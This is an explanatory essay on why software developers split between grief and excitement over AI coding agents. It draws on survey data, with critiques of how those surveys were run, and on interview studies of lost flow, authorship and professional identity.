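# Why software developers split between grief and excitement over AI automation

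## What has AI changed in a programmer's work, and why might motives now matter?

Coding agents are AI systems that take a goal and then plan, write, run and revise code over many steps with limited human input. They now produce much of the code that software developers used to type. Some developers say they are grieving, while others call this the best period of their careers. In March 2026 the web developer Les Orchard proposed in *Grief and the AI Split* that developers had always wanted different things from programming, and that AI made the difference visible. Whether that explanation is plausible depends on what the job consisted of and which parts the agents have taken over.

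### A small task by hand

A public library's website might email borrowers at nine in the morning when a book is due. If the emails start arriving at ten after the clocks go forward in March, a librarian reports the fault, and someone adds it to the project's issue tracker, a shared list of things to fix or build.

To understand the issue, the developer who picks it up reads the part of the program that schedules emails and finds that it uses winter time all year. Her design can either shift the schedule by an hour twice a year or store the library's time zone and work out the hour from that. She chooses the second and writes perhaps thirty lines of code. She also writes a test, a short program that sets the date to late March and checks that the email still leaves at nine. The test fails, so she debugs the code by tracing the program's steps until she finds a second place that still uses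 winter time.

The next steps are much the same in most software teams, as *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes. The developer bundles her changes with a short description into a commit, a reversible entry in the project's history. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her commits to the shared code. A colleague reads the change (code review), asks for corrections if something looks wrong, and merges it into the main version. Borrowers get the fix with the next release, a numbered version of the whole program.

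Even before AI assistants, Microsoft developers spent little of their time on development, according to *Today was a Good Day*, a study of 5,971 responses. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent their last five working days. Coding new features took about 11% of the time, slightly less than meetings and communication; debugging took 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. In an ideal week, they would have spent about 20% on coding and about 15% on design. These percentages are rough, because only 8% of the invited developers answered, all at one company and during a security drive there. Still, these developers wanted to spend more time coding, which is the step that AI tools were first used to automate.

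The same survey gives a hint that wants and satisfaction go together. Among developers who were very satisfied with their week, the time they spent on each activity differed from their ideal by 4.7 percentage points on average. Among the very dissatisfied the gap was 10.4 points. (A bad week may also change what people say they would like to be doing.)

### The same task with AI

In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) sort AI coding tools by who carries out the work. The early tools propose text that the developer has to read, put in the right place and run, while the later ones operate the computer themselves.

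Code completion was the first kind to spread widely. GitHub, a site that hosts code for many software projects, previewed its Copilot tool in June 2021 and made it generally available a year later. With completion, the developer at the library still finds the fault and chooses the fix. She types the first line of a function that converts times, the tool suggests the remaining lines, and she accepts or edits them. She types less and has to look up fewer things.

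Chat assistants followed, starting with ChatGPT in November 2022. Now she can paste the scheduling code into a chat window, ask why the emails are late in summer, and get an explanation and a corrected version. The model does some of the understanding and debugging, but it has only what she pasted. She still copies the answer back into the program, runs the test herself, and returns with the error message if the test fails.

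Agents ended this back-and-forth. Quispe and Xu date the first widely used ones, Devin and SWE-agent, to around March 2024. They date the mass market to between November 2024 and May 2025, when the code editors Cursor and Windsurf added agent modes, as did Copilot, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent arrived. In late 2023, the best model resolved just under 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from faults in real projects. By May 2025, a leading model resolved more than 70% of a human-checked set of such tasks.

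With an agent, the developer describes the late emails in a sentence or two. The agent searches the repository (the project's whole store of code), edits the files, writes and runs the test, and uses any error message to try again. Demirer and colleagues distinguish synchronous agents from asynchronous ones. A synchronous agent works while the developer watches and approves its edits as they come. An asynchronous agent works alone after she assigns it the issue, as she would to a colleague. She does something else and is later notified that it has opened a draft pull request.

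In that last arrangement, she specifies the fix, judges it, and decides whether to merge it. Researchers call this directing, checking and correcting "supervisory engineering work." She may never have opened the scheduling code before the pull request arrived. To review the change well, she still has to understand that code, but she now has to learn it by reading, whereas she used to learn much of it by writing.

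Demirer and colleagues put the human share of such work into a small formula. Where an agent generates something and a person has to check it, the usable output is

min(*a*, *φh*)

where *a* is the amount the agent generates, *h* the hours the person spends reviewing, and *φ* the amount she can review in an hour. Suppose an agent opens twenty pull requests in a day, and the developer has four hours for review and gets through two an hour. Eight are usable. A faster agent would not raise that number. Their data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers fit the picture fairly well: adopting all the generations of tools, from completion to asynchronous agents, went with about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pressure inside 718 companies. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented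 more, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

### How much agents now do

The broadest recent figures come from *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said that agents alone wrote 47% of it, that they wrote 38% with some AI assistance, and that they wrote 27% unaided. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.

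Individual developers varied widely around the averages. JetBrains grouped the respondents by how they write code. About 31% were "agentic coders", who left 84% of their code to agents, while 23% still wrote about three quarters of their code by hand. The rest were in between.

Counts from public code are lower than these self-reports. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted agents by February 2026. Amplifying's daily index of coding agents (2026) found visible signs of an agent on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests, in data to 1 December. But agents often leave no sign. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) looked only at new projects and found agents throughout its sample. Agents had built a large proportion of those projects almost entirely, and the study still missed a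 significant amount of agent activity. The figures also measure different things, since a repository may contain one agent-written commit or ten thousand.

Even code review is no longer reliably done by humans. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev. In it, 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in review looking like a problem.

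### Three motives, and Orchard's hypothesis

People want at least three things from programming that bear on how they might take all this.

The craft motive is wanting to program because writing code is enjoyable and a source of pride. *Making Computers Do Things is Fun* (Orchard, 2025) quotes a developer with this motive, David Celis, who says he became a software engineer because writing code is fun and asks why he would ever surrender that to AI.

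The income motive is wanting to program for pay and job security. *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft* (2026), an essay by a full-time open-source maintainer, describes developers whose workplaces compare their output with that of colleagues who use AI assistants, and who use the assistants themselves because they need the job.

The leverage motive is wanting to get more or larger things built for each hour of one's own effort. Orchard's best example is himself. As a boy he learned assembly language, a laborious way of instructing a computer directly, because it drew lines on his Commodore 64 much faster than BASIC did. Recently, he used Anthropic's Claude to help build several small tools he had wanted for years, including a news feed reader. He says writing the code was far less fun than having the tool.

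Most people hold all three motives in different proportions. Orchard cares most about the result, but he also appreciates clean code and writes that he cannot afford to opt out of tools his industry is pushing.

Orchard's hypothesis starts from the observation that such proportions used to be invisible. While everyone wrote code by hand, the developer who enjoyed writing the thirty lines and the one who only wanted the emails sent at nine used the same editors, opened the same kind of pull request and shipped the same products. With agents, a developer can either hand over the writing and concentrate on directing the work, or keep writing. Developers now choose differently, and according to Orchard, their choices show what drew each of them to programming.

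This argument claims that the motives are older than the tools, and that they explain today's choices and, with them, much of the grief and excitement. Orchard's evidence for both claims is personal. He remembers university mathematics classes in which some students loved proofs for their own sake, while he became interested only when matrices could rotate shapes in a video game. He also noticed that developers who wrote essays of mourning miss the act of writing code, which he does not. These observations are a good reason to form the hypothesis but only weak evidence for it, since people's memories of why they started something are easily coloured by how they feel about it now. In his earlier essay, Orchard called the divide a spectrum, with overlap.

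Inferring developers' motives from their choices is also less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that they choose freely. *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft* disputes this. It argues that nobody forbids writing code by hand, but the market penalizes it, so a person who loves the craft and needs the salary may use agents all day. Others avoid AI for reasons unrelated to craft. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in a round-up of reactions also called *Grief and the AI Split* (2026), points to good programmers who object on principle, whose current project suits the tools badly, or who have not taken the time to learn them. The JetBrains figures suggest that circumstances matter a good deal, since AI use varies by region and programming language more than love of the craft is likely to. In East Asia, 32–35% of developers have agents write more than four fifths of their code,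 against about 16% in Europe and the UK, and programmers who work mainly in C and C++ write far more by hand than those who use JavaScript.

The main objection is that developers may not come in kinds at all. Julieta Frade, a front-end developer, raises it in Significa's *Nostalgia for a job I still have* (2026). At work she cares about the code itself, and wants clean functions and a structure that holds up when somebody else takes it over months later. In her spare time, she and some friends are building an app that would have taken them at least a year without AI and has already been running for weeks. She does not care what that code looks like. So the same person gives opposite answers to Orchard's question depending on the project. The open-source maintainer does so within a single job, writing the interesting code by hand and giving the repetitive parts to a model. Grants pay for that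 work, and no employer compares its pace with anyone else's.

Frade's example is slightly less damaging than it first seems, because wanting sound code for the colleague who inherits it is a concern for quality, which a developer can have without enjoying writing it. But she also misses the slow, absorbed attention that hard bugs used to require, which is the craft motive in the strict sense, and she has that motive alongside her delight in the app.

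Motives may therefore depend on the situation as much as on the person. If they depend mainly on the person, a developer who prizes writing code should be wary of agents on nearly every project. If they depend mainly on the situation, the same developer's survey answers should vary between projects about as much as answers vary between developers. Researchers would need to ask each person about several tasks to distinguish these possibilities, because a survey that asks once about work in general can't show whether a person's answers change.

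## How many developers are pleased, and how many are distressed?

The largest surveys of developers are of this one-off kind, but unlike Orchard's essays and the replies to them, they can give a rough idea of how many are pleased or displeased.

### Favourability since 2023

The main series of data comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Its yearly survey began in 2011 and has asked about AI tools since 2023. The latest round (Stack Overflow, 2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,428 respondents rated their attitude to using AI tools at work. About 62% were favourable, 15% neutral and 22% unfavourable. Only 7% were very unfavourable, while 32% were very favourable.

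Daily users were keener, with 71% favourable and the rest neutral, unsure or unfavourable, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). People who like a tool use it more, but using it may also make them like it more, so the gap does not show which came first.

The share of developers favourable to AI fell from 77% in Stack Overflow's *Hype or not* (2023) to 72% in its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and 60% in Stack Overflow (2025). The unfavourable share rose from 6% to 20% between 2024 and 2025. Favourability varied little with experience in 2025, at 63% among developers with one to five years of work and 60% among those with more than ten.

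Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) attributes the drop to frustration with answers that are almost right, and its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes novelty giving way to sober evaluation. Both explanations are plausible, but the respondent counts suggest that the drop may have more to do with who answered the survey.

In 2024, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI tools, and 24% said they neither did nor planned to. Only 45,873 people answered the question about how favourably they viewed the tools, almost exactly the number who used them or planned to, so Stack Overflow apparently did not ask the others. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered the one about favourability, including the 16% who had no plans to use AI.

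People who refuse a tool seldom think well of it. Suppose that none of the refusers in 2025 were favourable. All the favourable answers (59.7% of the total) then came from the other 83.8% of respondents, and favourability among users and planners was

59.7 / 83.8 ≈ 71%

This is an upper limit, since a few refusers may like tools that their employers forbid. But it is within a percentage point of the 2024 figure, so most of the apparent drop in enthusiasm could come from asking more people.

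The small recovery in 2026 is no easier to interpret. Almost as many people answered that year's question about trust in AI as answered the one about favourability, and only 74 of those who answered the trust question, about half a percent, said they were unsure or did not use AI. If the same people answered both questions, the 62% favourability figure comes almost entirely from users. It should then be compared with the 72% of 2024, and favourability would have fallen by ten points, whereas the published figures show a rise of two since 2025. The headline percentages are not like for like, but a researcher could make a fair comparison using the individual answers, which Stack Overflow publishes.

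The milder positive answer also changed, from "favorable" in 2025 to "somewhat favorable" in 2026. Some people who would have chosen "favorable" may have found the new label too weak and chosen "very favorable" instead, which could explain part of the rise in that answer from 23% to 32%. The milder negative label changed in the same way, which should have increased "very unfavorable" answers, so the new wording can't explain why they fell from 10% to 7%. Some strong opponents may have softened, or they may have stopped taking the survey.

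### Did trust rise from 31% to 87%?

The change in the survey's wording matters most for the boldest claim in the 2026 results, that the share of respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year.

In 2025 Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output. About 3% said they highly trusted it and 30% somewhat trusted it, which makes 33%. Another 46% somewhat or highly distrusted it. (The 31% in the 2026 comparison matches neither this total nor the 29% that Stack Overflow gave when it announced the 2025 results.)

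The 2026 question replaced this scale with a set of conditions:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
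| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The first four answers add up to 87%. If the developer who fixed the library's reminder emails read every line an agent wrote because she expected mistakes, she would probably have said in 2025 that she somewhat distrusted AI. In 2026 she could truthfully choose the first answer in the table, and Stack Overflow would count her as trusting AI.

If only the two answers about "many tasks" count as trust, the total is 23%, well below the previous year's 33%. Neither way of counting measures a change in opinion, because the two questions have no answer in common. Trust may have grown somewhat, since frequent users tend to trust AI more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users.

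The earlier decline in trust, from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, has the same weakness as the decline in favourability. The number of people who answered in 2024 roughly matches the number then using AI tools, but in 2025 non-users answered too. If every trusting answer in 2025 came from a current user, trust among users was about 42%, almost the same as in 2024.

### Who takes these surveys

These figures describe only people who chose to take part. Stack Overflow recruits its respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). If Stack Overflow had picked the 14,428 respondents at random from the world's developers, the 62% would be accurate to within a percentage point. A larger sample would reduce random error, but it wouldn't correct the bias from missing developers who never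 see the invitation.

The Stack Overflow survey probably misses more heavy AI users than it used to. Stack Overflow (2023) had more than 90,000 respondents, and by 2026 the number had fallen by about two thirds. Over the same period, many developers began asking AI their questions instead, and in 2026, 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Someone who takes every problem to an agent has little reason to visit the site and may never hear of the survey. The remaining respondents could therefore be more sceptical of AI than developers in general, although nobody has measured by how much.

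Surveys that advertise AI as their subject have the opposite problem. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes a warning from a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers that such surveys are more likely to attract people who already use AI and care about it. Some survey-makers try to correct their samples by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) weighted 24,534 responses by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products, but cautions that JetBrains users may still have been more likely to reply. Weighting by country also cannot help if, within each country, the people with strong feelings about AI are the ones who answer.

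Respondents also change from year to year, so a trend can appear even if no one's situation or opinion has changed. This may have happened with Stack Overflow's results on one-person businesses. The share of respondents who said they worked in an organization of one rose from 3.9% in 2025 to 10.5% in 2026, but according to Stack Overflow's blog, the share calling themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed stayed about the same. The results page presents the increase as developers finding freedom in self-employment, backed by teams of agents, which would fit the leverage motive very well. But if agents had drawn many employees into business on their own, the self-employed share should have risen too. Existing freelancers may have started working alone more often, or may have answered the question about organization size differently. The blog calls its evidence for AI-powered solo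 companies anecdotal.

### Why job satisfaction is a poor measure of grief over AI

Respondents in 2026 were gloomier about work than about AI tools. Of the 18,876 who answered, 22% were happy at work, 45% were "complacent" and 33% were not happy.

Those labels are Stack Overflow's and are based on respondents' ratings of their job from 0 to 10. In LinearB's *Are only 20 percent of devs happy*, a Stack Overflow analyst explained that only a 9 or 10 counts as happy. The scale follows the Net Promoter Score, a measure of customer loyalty that conventionally puts 7 and 8 in the middle band and everything lower at the bottom. Kun found in *Cracking the Code to Developer Satisfaction* that 8 was the most common score in the 2025 data among employed and self-employed professionals with at least three years' experience. So a "complacent" developer may well have rated their job 8, and "not happy"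 can include developers who gave theirs a 6.

It is tempting to connect the unhappy third with the arrival of agents. The previous two years make that difficult.

| Year | Favourable to AI tools | Happy at work | "Complacent" | Not happy at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72% | 20.2% | 47.7% | 32.1% |
| 2025 | 60% | 24.5% | 47.1% | 28.4% |
| 2026 | 62% | 22.2% | 45.1% | 32.6% |

Developers were about as unhappy in May 2024, before agents reached a mass market, as in 2026. Their most common frustration then was technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in old code that make it hard to change. Satisfaction rose in 2025, even as the share of respondents using AI tools grew from 62% to 79%. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) gives higher pay in certain roles as the likely reason.

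Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in an April 2026 poll. Satisfaction fell over roughly the same period, which is the strongest evidence for blaming AI, but hiring was also weak, and the fall only returned satisfaction to about its earlier level. Satisfaction also differs more between countries than it changed in either year. In 2025, 29% of American respondents were happy at work, compared with 19% of German respondents, though developers in both countries could buy the same tools.

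Kun did find that, in the 2025 data, developers who did not see AI as a threat to their job were happier in it. Fear of AI may make a job less satisfying, but a bad job may also make developers more fearful, and an employer in trouble may cause both the fear and the dissatisfaction.

Surveys of what makes developers happy do not settle the matter either, because the results depend on the options offered. In 2024 respondents divided 100 points among nine sources of satisfaction, and improving the quality of code and developer environments came first with about 21 points. A year later the top answers were autonomy and trust, competitive pay and solving real-world problems. The 2024 list did not include pay or autonomy, so the difference does not show that developers' priorities changed. It also omitted the enjoyment of writing code, so it could not have detected the craft motive.

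### A more divided picture

Another survey from 2026 found much more hostility to AI. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) collected answers from 5,463 people between July and September and asked them for the first time about AI. It offered nine positions, from "100% negative" to "100% positive":

| Overall opinion of AI | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% negative | 314 | 6% |
| Mostly negative | 489 | 10% |
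| Negative | 660 | 14% |
| Slightly negative | 451 | 9% |
| Neutral | 530 | 11% |
| Slightly positive | 729 | 15% |
| Positive | 1,087 | 22% |
| Mostly positive | 456 | 9% |
| 100% positive | 150 | 3% |

Half the Devographics respondents were positive and 39% negative. (The accompanying text gives 42% negative, but the counts do not add up to that.) The negative share is well above Stack Overflow's 22%, but the surveys had different samples and asked different questions. Stack Overflow asked about using AI tools at work, while Devographics asked for an overall opinion of AI. A developer who likes her coding agent but worries about AI's effect on schools or elections could answer the first question favourably and the second negatively.

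Miranda Heath, the researcher who wrote the survey's overview, calls these views heavily polarised. The table has peaks at "negative" and "positive", with fewer people between them, but these are also the two plainest labels, and the wording could produce both peaks even if opinions were spread smoothly. The scale treats "mostly negative" as stronger than "negative", which is not how most people would use the words. Someone with an ordinary dislike of AI might choose "negative" without comparing it with the options next to it.

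Few respondents felt wholly delighted or appalled. Fewer than one in ten chose either "100%" answer, while 35% chose neutral or one of the "slightly" answers on either side of it. The median answer was neutral.

Devographics also asked about recent mental state, which comes closer to measuring distress. Of the 4,484 respondents, 66% had recently lost motivation or interest for work, 60% felt more cynical about their work or industry, and 51% had trouble focusing on tasks they used to enjoy. This trouble focusing sounds much like the loss that grieving developers describe.

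These percentages probably make the problem look more common than it is. The published list of answers has no "none of the above", so respondents with no symptoms could do little except skip the question, and about 18% of respondents skipped it. Of everyone who took the survey, 54% had lost motivation and 42% had trouble with tasks they used to enjoy. Those figures are still high, but this was the first time Devographics had asked, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. The question also didn't mention AI, although twelve people wrote in "AI fatigue".

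Sixty-two percent of respondents had experienced burnout at some point in their career, the same as the year before. This measure includes burnout from years ago, so it would change slowly even if AI agents were wearing people out.

Worry about the future was less widespread than low motivation. About 26% thought it likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, and half thought it unlikely. Nearly one in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months. Heath suggests that AI is adding to this insecurity. It may be, but respondents could also have been thinking of weak hiring, illness or a failing employer.

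### Two camps, a continuum or mixed feelings

The survey results fit a continuum better than two camps. If developers formed two camps, most answers would fall near the ends of the scale, with few in between. On Stack Overflow's five-point scale in 2026, the shares from very favourable to very unfavourable were 32%, 30%, 15%, 15% and 7%, with no second peak at the unfavourable end. The Devographics results come closer to a division, but a third of those respondents sat at or next to the middle, and the labels may have produced the dip there. Across the surveys, between half and two thirds of respondents lean towards AI, and a substantial minority lean against it, few of them strongly.

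A single scale measures mixed feelings poorly, however. A developer who is delighted by what she can build and sad about how she now builds it has to combine the two feelings into one answer. She might choose "neutral", the same answer a colleague with no feelings about AI would give.

Other questions show that many people hold both favourable and unfavourable views. In 2025, 60% of Stack Overflow's respondents were favourable to AI tools, and 87% of those who answered a question about agents were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide. Even allowing for the people who skipped that question, at least about a third of respondents must have been both favourable and concerned. But concern about accuracy is more a judgement than an emotion, and an enthusiast can have it without feeling conflicted.

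Evidence about emotions themselves is more limited. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), respondents could tick as many emotions about AI as they liked, and 77% ticked at least one positive and one negative emotion. The respondents included other tech workers, such as designers and product managers, so the figure may not hold for developers. None of these surveys asked a random sample of developers what they felt.

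So the surveys point to a continuum of opinion, with little evidence of two separate camps, and many developers probably have mixed feelings. How many are grieving remains unknown. An unfavourable rating may reflect a security worry rather than grief, while Frade, who misses the slow work on hard bugs but loves the app that AI helped her build, could honestly give a favourable one.

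## What do developers say they have lost and gained?

Surveys can count unfavourable answers, but they seldom include questions about what developers miss or enjoy. Developers have described both at length in essays, and researchers have begun to interview them on the subject.

In *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) interviewed 21 software engineers in different roles and organizations and grouped their answers into recurring themes. He uses the term "AI-induced displacement" for the way AI tools unsettle engineers' sense of craft, identity and professional belonging. It has six dimensions: how engineers justify adopting AI-produced solutions, shifts in professional identity, conflicts with ethical and professional norms, broken focus, changes in recognition and collaboration within teams, and the erosion of the work's meaning.

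For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish firm of 1,200 employees that builds software for public health, taxation and other regulated fields. Ten were software engineers, and the rest were architects, testers and managers. The firm had begun promoting AI about a year earlier. Use was voluntary, but the firm asked employees to place themselves on a five-level "AI maturity" scale and hoped they would move up it.

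Alami and colleagues labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels, and showed a report to 12 of the interviewees, who broadly agreed that it matched their experience. They describe five negative psychological effects. Three are strains of working with AI: anxiety about being responsible for its output, the mental load of checking it, and distress at how fast AI changes. The other two, which they call craft identity disruption and the erosion of meaning and satisfaction, come closest to what the essayists mourn.

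### Absorption in the work

In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, the engineer and newsletter writer Gergely Orosz says that some of his best memories of building software are of coding itself. He would hold several ideas in his head while typing them out, then run the program and see it work. Psychologists use the term "flow" for this full absorption in a task, in which people often lose track of time. Simon Højberg, a front-end engineer quoted in Conffab's *The Programmer Identity Crisis* (2025), expects "scattered cognition" to replace flow as developers switch their attention between several agents.

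The closest thing to a measurement comes from Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*. Between June and September 2026 they asked programmers to rate 26 statements, such as "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person rated every statement twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The main analysis covers 48 people who had used AI: 33 software engineers, nine students and six researchers or teachers. These are some of the largest and smallest differences:

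| Activity or experience | Average without AI | Average with AI | People rating it lower / same / higher with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 | 34 / 11 / 3 |
| Deep focus in which time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 | 26 / 18 / 4 |
| Control over the code's design | 4.54 | 3.38 | 30 / 15 / 3 |
| Talking through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 | 26 / 19 / 3 |
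| Reviewing other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 | 18 / 30 / 0 |
| Switching between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 | 5 / 25 / 18 |
| Restructuring existing code | 3.92 | 4.04 | 11 / 20 / 17 |
| Writing large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 | 16 / 12 / 20 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 | 14 / 23 / 11 |

Mali and colleagues suggest that developers lose focus because an agent may work for seconds, minutes or hours while the developer waits or turns to something else. The rise in task switching is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test whether the people who switched more were the ones who lost focus.

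In the bottom rows of the table, the average rating for writing original code barely changes with AI, which is surprising if agents write the code. The average moves little partly because 16 people gave a lower rating with AI and 20 gave a higher one, and the two groups cancel out. Some respondents may also have counted code they directed an agent to write as code they wrote. The survey did not define "programming with AI", so some people may have been thinking of code completion and others of agents. Of the activities in the table, only finding and fixing bugs passed the researchers' test for being practically unchanged.

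The ratings also don't measure whether anyone minded the difference. The largest drop is in searching documentation and forums, and a developer may be glad not to read twenty forum posts to find one setting. Deep focus is more likely to be a real loss, because people elsewhere say unprompted that they miss it.

Respondents rated programming with and without AI side by side, and many rated the latter partly from memory, so nostalgia may have raised its scores and widened the gaps. Across all the statements, people with at least five years' experience rated programming with AI an average of 0.64 points lower than programming without it, compared with 0.10 points lower for newer programmers. This difference could mean that experienced people had more to lose, or that they had more to be nostalgic about. The newer group had only 14 members, eight of them students, and the researchers chose the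 five-year boundary after collecting the data.

Mali and colleagues also heard from nine people who had never programmed with AI, but left them out of the main analysis. These nine expected a drop of 1.27 points, while users reported a drop of 0.48. They also expected to write far less original code and fix far fewer bugs, but users on average reported neither change. People who haven't used the tools may fear a larger loss than they would experience, or those who would lose the most may have avoided the tools.

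### Authorship

In *We mourn our craft*, the developer Nolan Lawson compares a finished project to an oil painting signed by the artist. He expects programmers to miss being able to say they made a project themselves.

Suppose the library's developer asks an agent to fix the reminder emails, then checks the fix, approves it and takes responsibility for it. An engineer at the Danish firm described his own work similarly, saying that he asked the AI, analyzed its answer and judged it good. Alami and colleagues call this ownership evaluative rather than generative, because he endorsed the solution without writing it.

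In their account, writing code becomes, over years of practice, the way an engineer shows competence to himself and others. When AI takes over the writing and leaves him to prompt it and judge the results, his idea of who he is no longer matches what he does all day, and he has to build a new identity. He also loses some of the pride and satisfaction he got from making the code. One engineer said he found it hard to separate himself from his work, and that he was now "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code".

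If this account is right, people whose job was never mainly to write code should feel less of this, and the counts by role are consistent with that. All ten engineers said at least one thing that the researchers labelled as craft identity disruption, compared with one of three architects, none of three testers and none of five managers. The testers' job was already to judge other people's work, and one of them said she really liked using AI to find gaps in her tests. The architects had often depended on developers to build their prototypes, and one of them described suddenly having "a developer in my back pocket".

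That same architect, though delighted with the AI tool, also complained that it was taking away the fun parts and had left him "just a prompt monkey". He missed being able to check his ideas in the code itself.

The numbers for architects and testers are too small to support firm conclusions, and the paper makes some errors in labeling quotes. It attributes almost the same sentence, about the final product feeling like something the speaker had not made, to two different engineers. It also repeats a test engineer's remark later under a program manager's label. If similar errors occurred in the coding, they could have changed the counts for the smaller roles.

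Still, the role pattern suggests a possible alternative to Orchard's hypothesis that AI has exposed motives developers always had. An engineer and a tester in the same firm may react differently because AI replaced the core of one job and assisted with the other, even if they came to software for the same reasons. Motives could also affect these reactions indirectly, since people who love writing code presumably choose jobs that involve it.

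Mali and colleagues found two more signs that developers' sense of authorship weakens. Respondents felt less control over the design, and 27 of the 48 associated losing track of what code is supposed to do more strongly with AI, while five associated it less strongly. The researchers use a theory of psychological ownership in which people come to feel something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately and investing themselves in it. An agent that writes the code can weaken all three, but a developer who argues over the design and reads every line can keep some of each.

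### The worth of hard-won skill

Orosz remembers finding his first university programming class daunting, feeling lost in the complicated codebase at his first job, and needing many years to get good. He now expects AI to write most of the code he ships. He says it already does a better job than he does in languages he knows less well.

Seeing a skill lose its value is a separate loss from losing authorship. An engineer at the Danish firm had been proud of his keyboard shortcuts and of how quickly he could find his way around a large program. He had worked hard at both, and they no longer mattered much. He could have felt this loss even if he were still the author of every line.

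Programmers have had their skills devalued in this way before. Lee (2026), in *On taking developments in software engineering personally*, recalls building a career on Objective-C, the language of early iPhone apps, until Apple introduced Swift as its replacement in 2014. He stopped working for a year and then moved to companies that had nothing to do with Apple. It took him four years to engage with Apple development again and eight to feel comfortable in Swift. Swift hadn't automated his work, and he could have written it by hand with as much authorship and absorption as before, but his expertise in Objective-C had lost value. He calls his reaction long and unhealthy. When AI assistants arrived, he at first reacted badly again, then asked what his knowledge could still contribute. His case suggests that grief over a devalued skill can pass, and that how long it lasts depends partly on what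 the person does next.

A skill can also fade from disuse. One of the heaviest AI users in the Danish study starts each day by coding by hand because he worries whether he would still be good at it if he lost access to AI. Appiah (2026) interviewed 12 senior engineers in mid-2025 for *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*. They described moving from "coder to conductor" and felt more autonomous, but anxiety about losing skills threatened their sense of competence.

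### Recognition and belonging

Programmers earn recognition partly by being the person others ask. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many now asked Claude first, and one estimated asking it 80–90% of their questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to him with questions less often, although he thought they got better answers and learned faster. Designers were amazed that a back-end engineer, who normally works on the parts of a program that users don't see, had built a complex interface. He told them that Claude had built it and he had only prompted it.

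About half of those interviewed said that collaboration in their teams had not changed, and some liked no longer having to take up a colleague's time. In the with-and-without study, 26 respondents rated talking through problems with colleagues lower with AI, and 19 rated it the same. Eighteen rated reviewing other developers' code lower, and none rated it higher. This seems to conflict with the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found inside companies, unless developers are now spending that time reviewing code that agents wrote.

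The clearest description of lost belonging is in the comments under Lawson's essay. Lawson used to maintain Pinafore, a program for reading a network of linked social media sites. A reader who had contributed two small changes to it wrote that Lawson had reviewed the first one, corrected it and credited them in the release notes, which they remembered as unusually welcoming. The reader supposed that AI could soon build them their own Pinafore, and perhaps already could, but then they and Lawson would never have met. Lawson agreed that the human element was being lost, and recalled the man who had welcomed him into his first shared project.

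The exchange is about a stranger's kindness in reading someone's code, which both people could value without enjoying typing code. Developers can also stop feeling that they belong in the profession because of the people who lead it. *A programmer's loss of a social identity* (ratfactor, 2026) follows up on the programmer's earlier essay about his agony over where the technology industry's leaders were taking it. He writes that everything in the earlier essay is even more true now.

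### Grief for the craft and grief for the world around it

Orchard says he also grieved, during an adjustment period of 18 to 24 months. At first he feared that he would not understand the new tools, would be unable to judge their output, and would have no more puzzles to solve. None of these fears came true for him. He could still tell when code was wrong, and his puzzles shifted from writing functions to arranging whole systems and directing the assistant.

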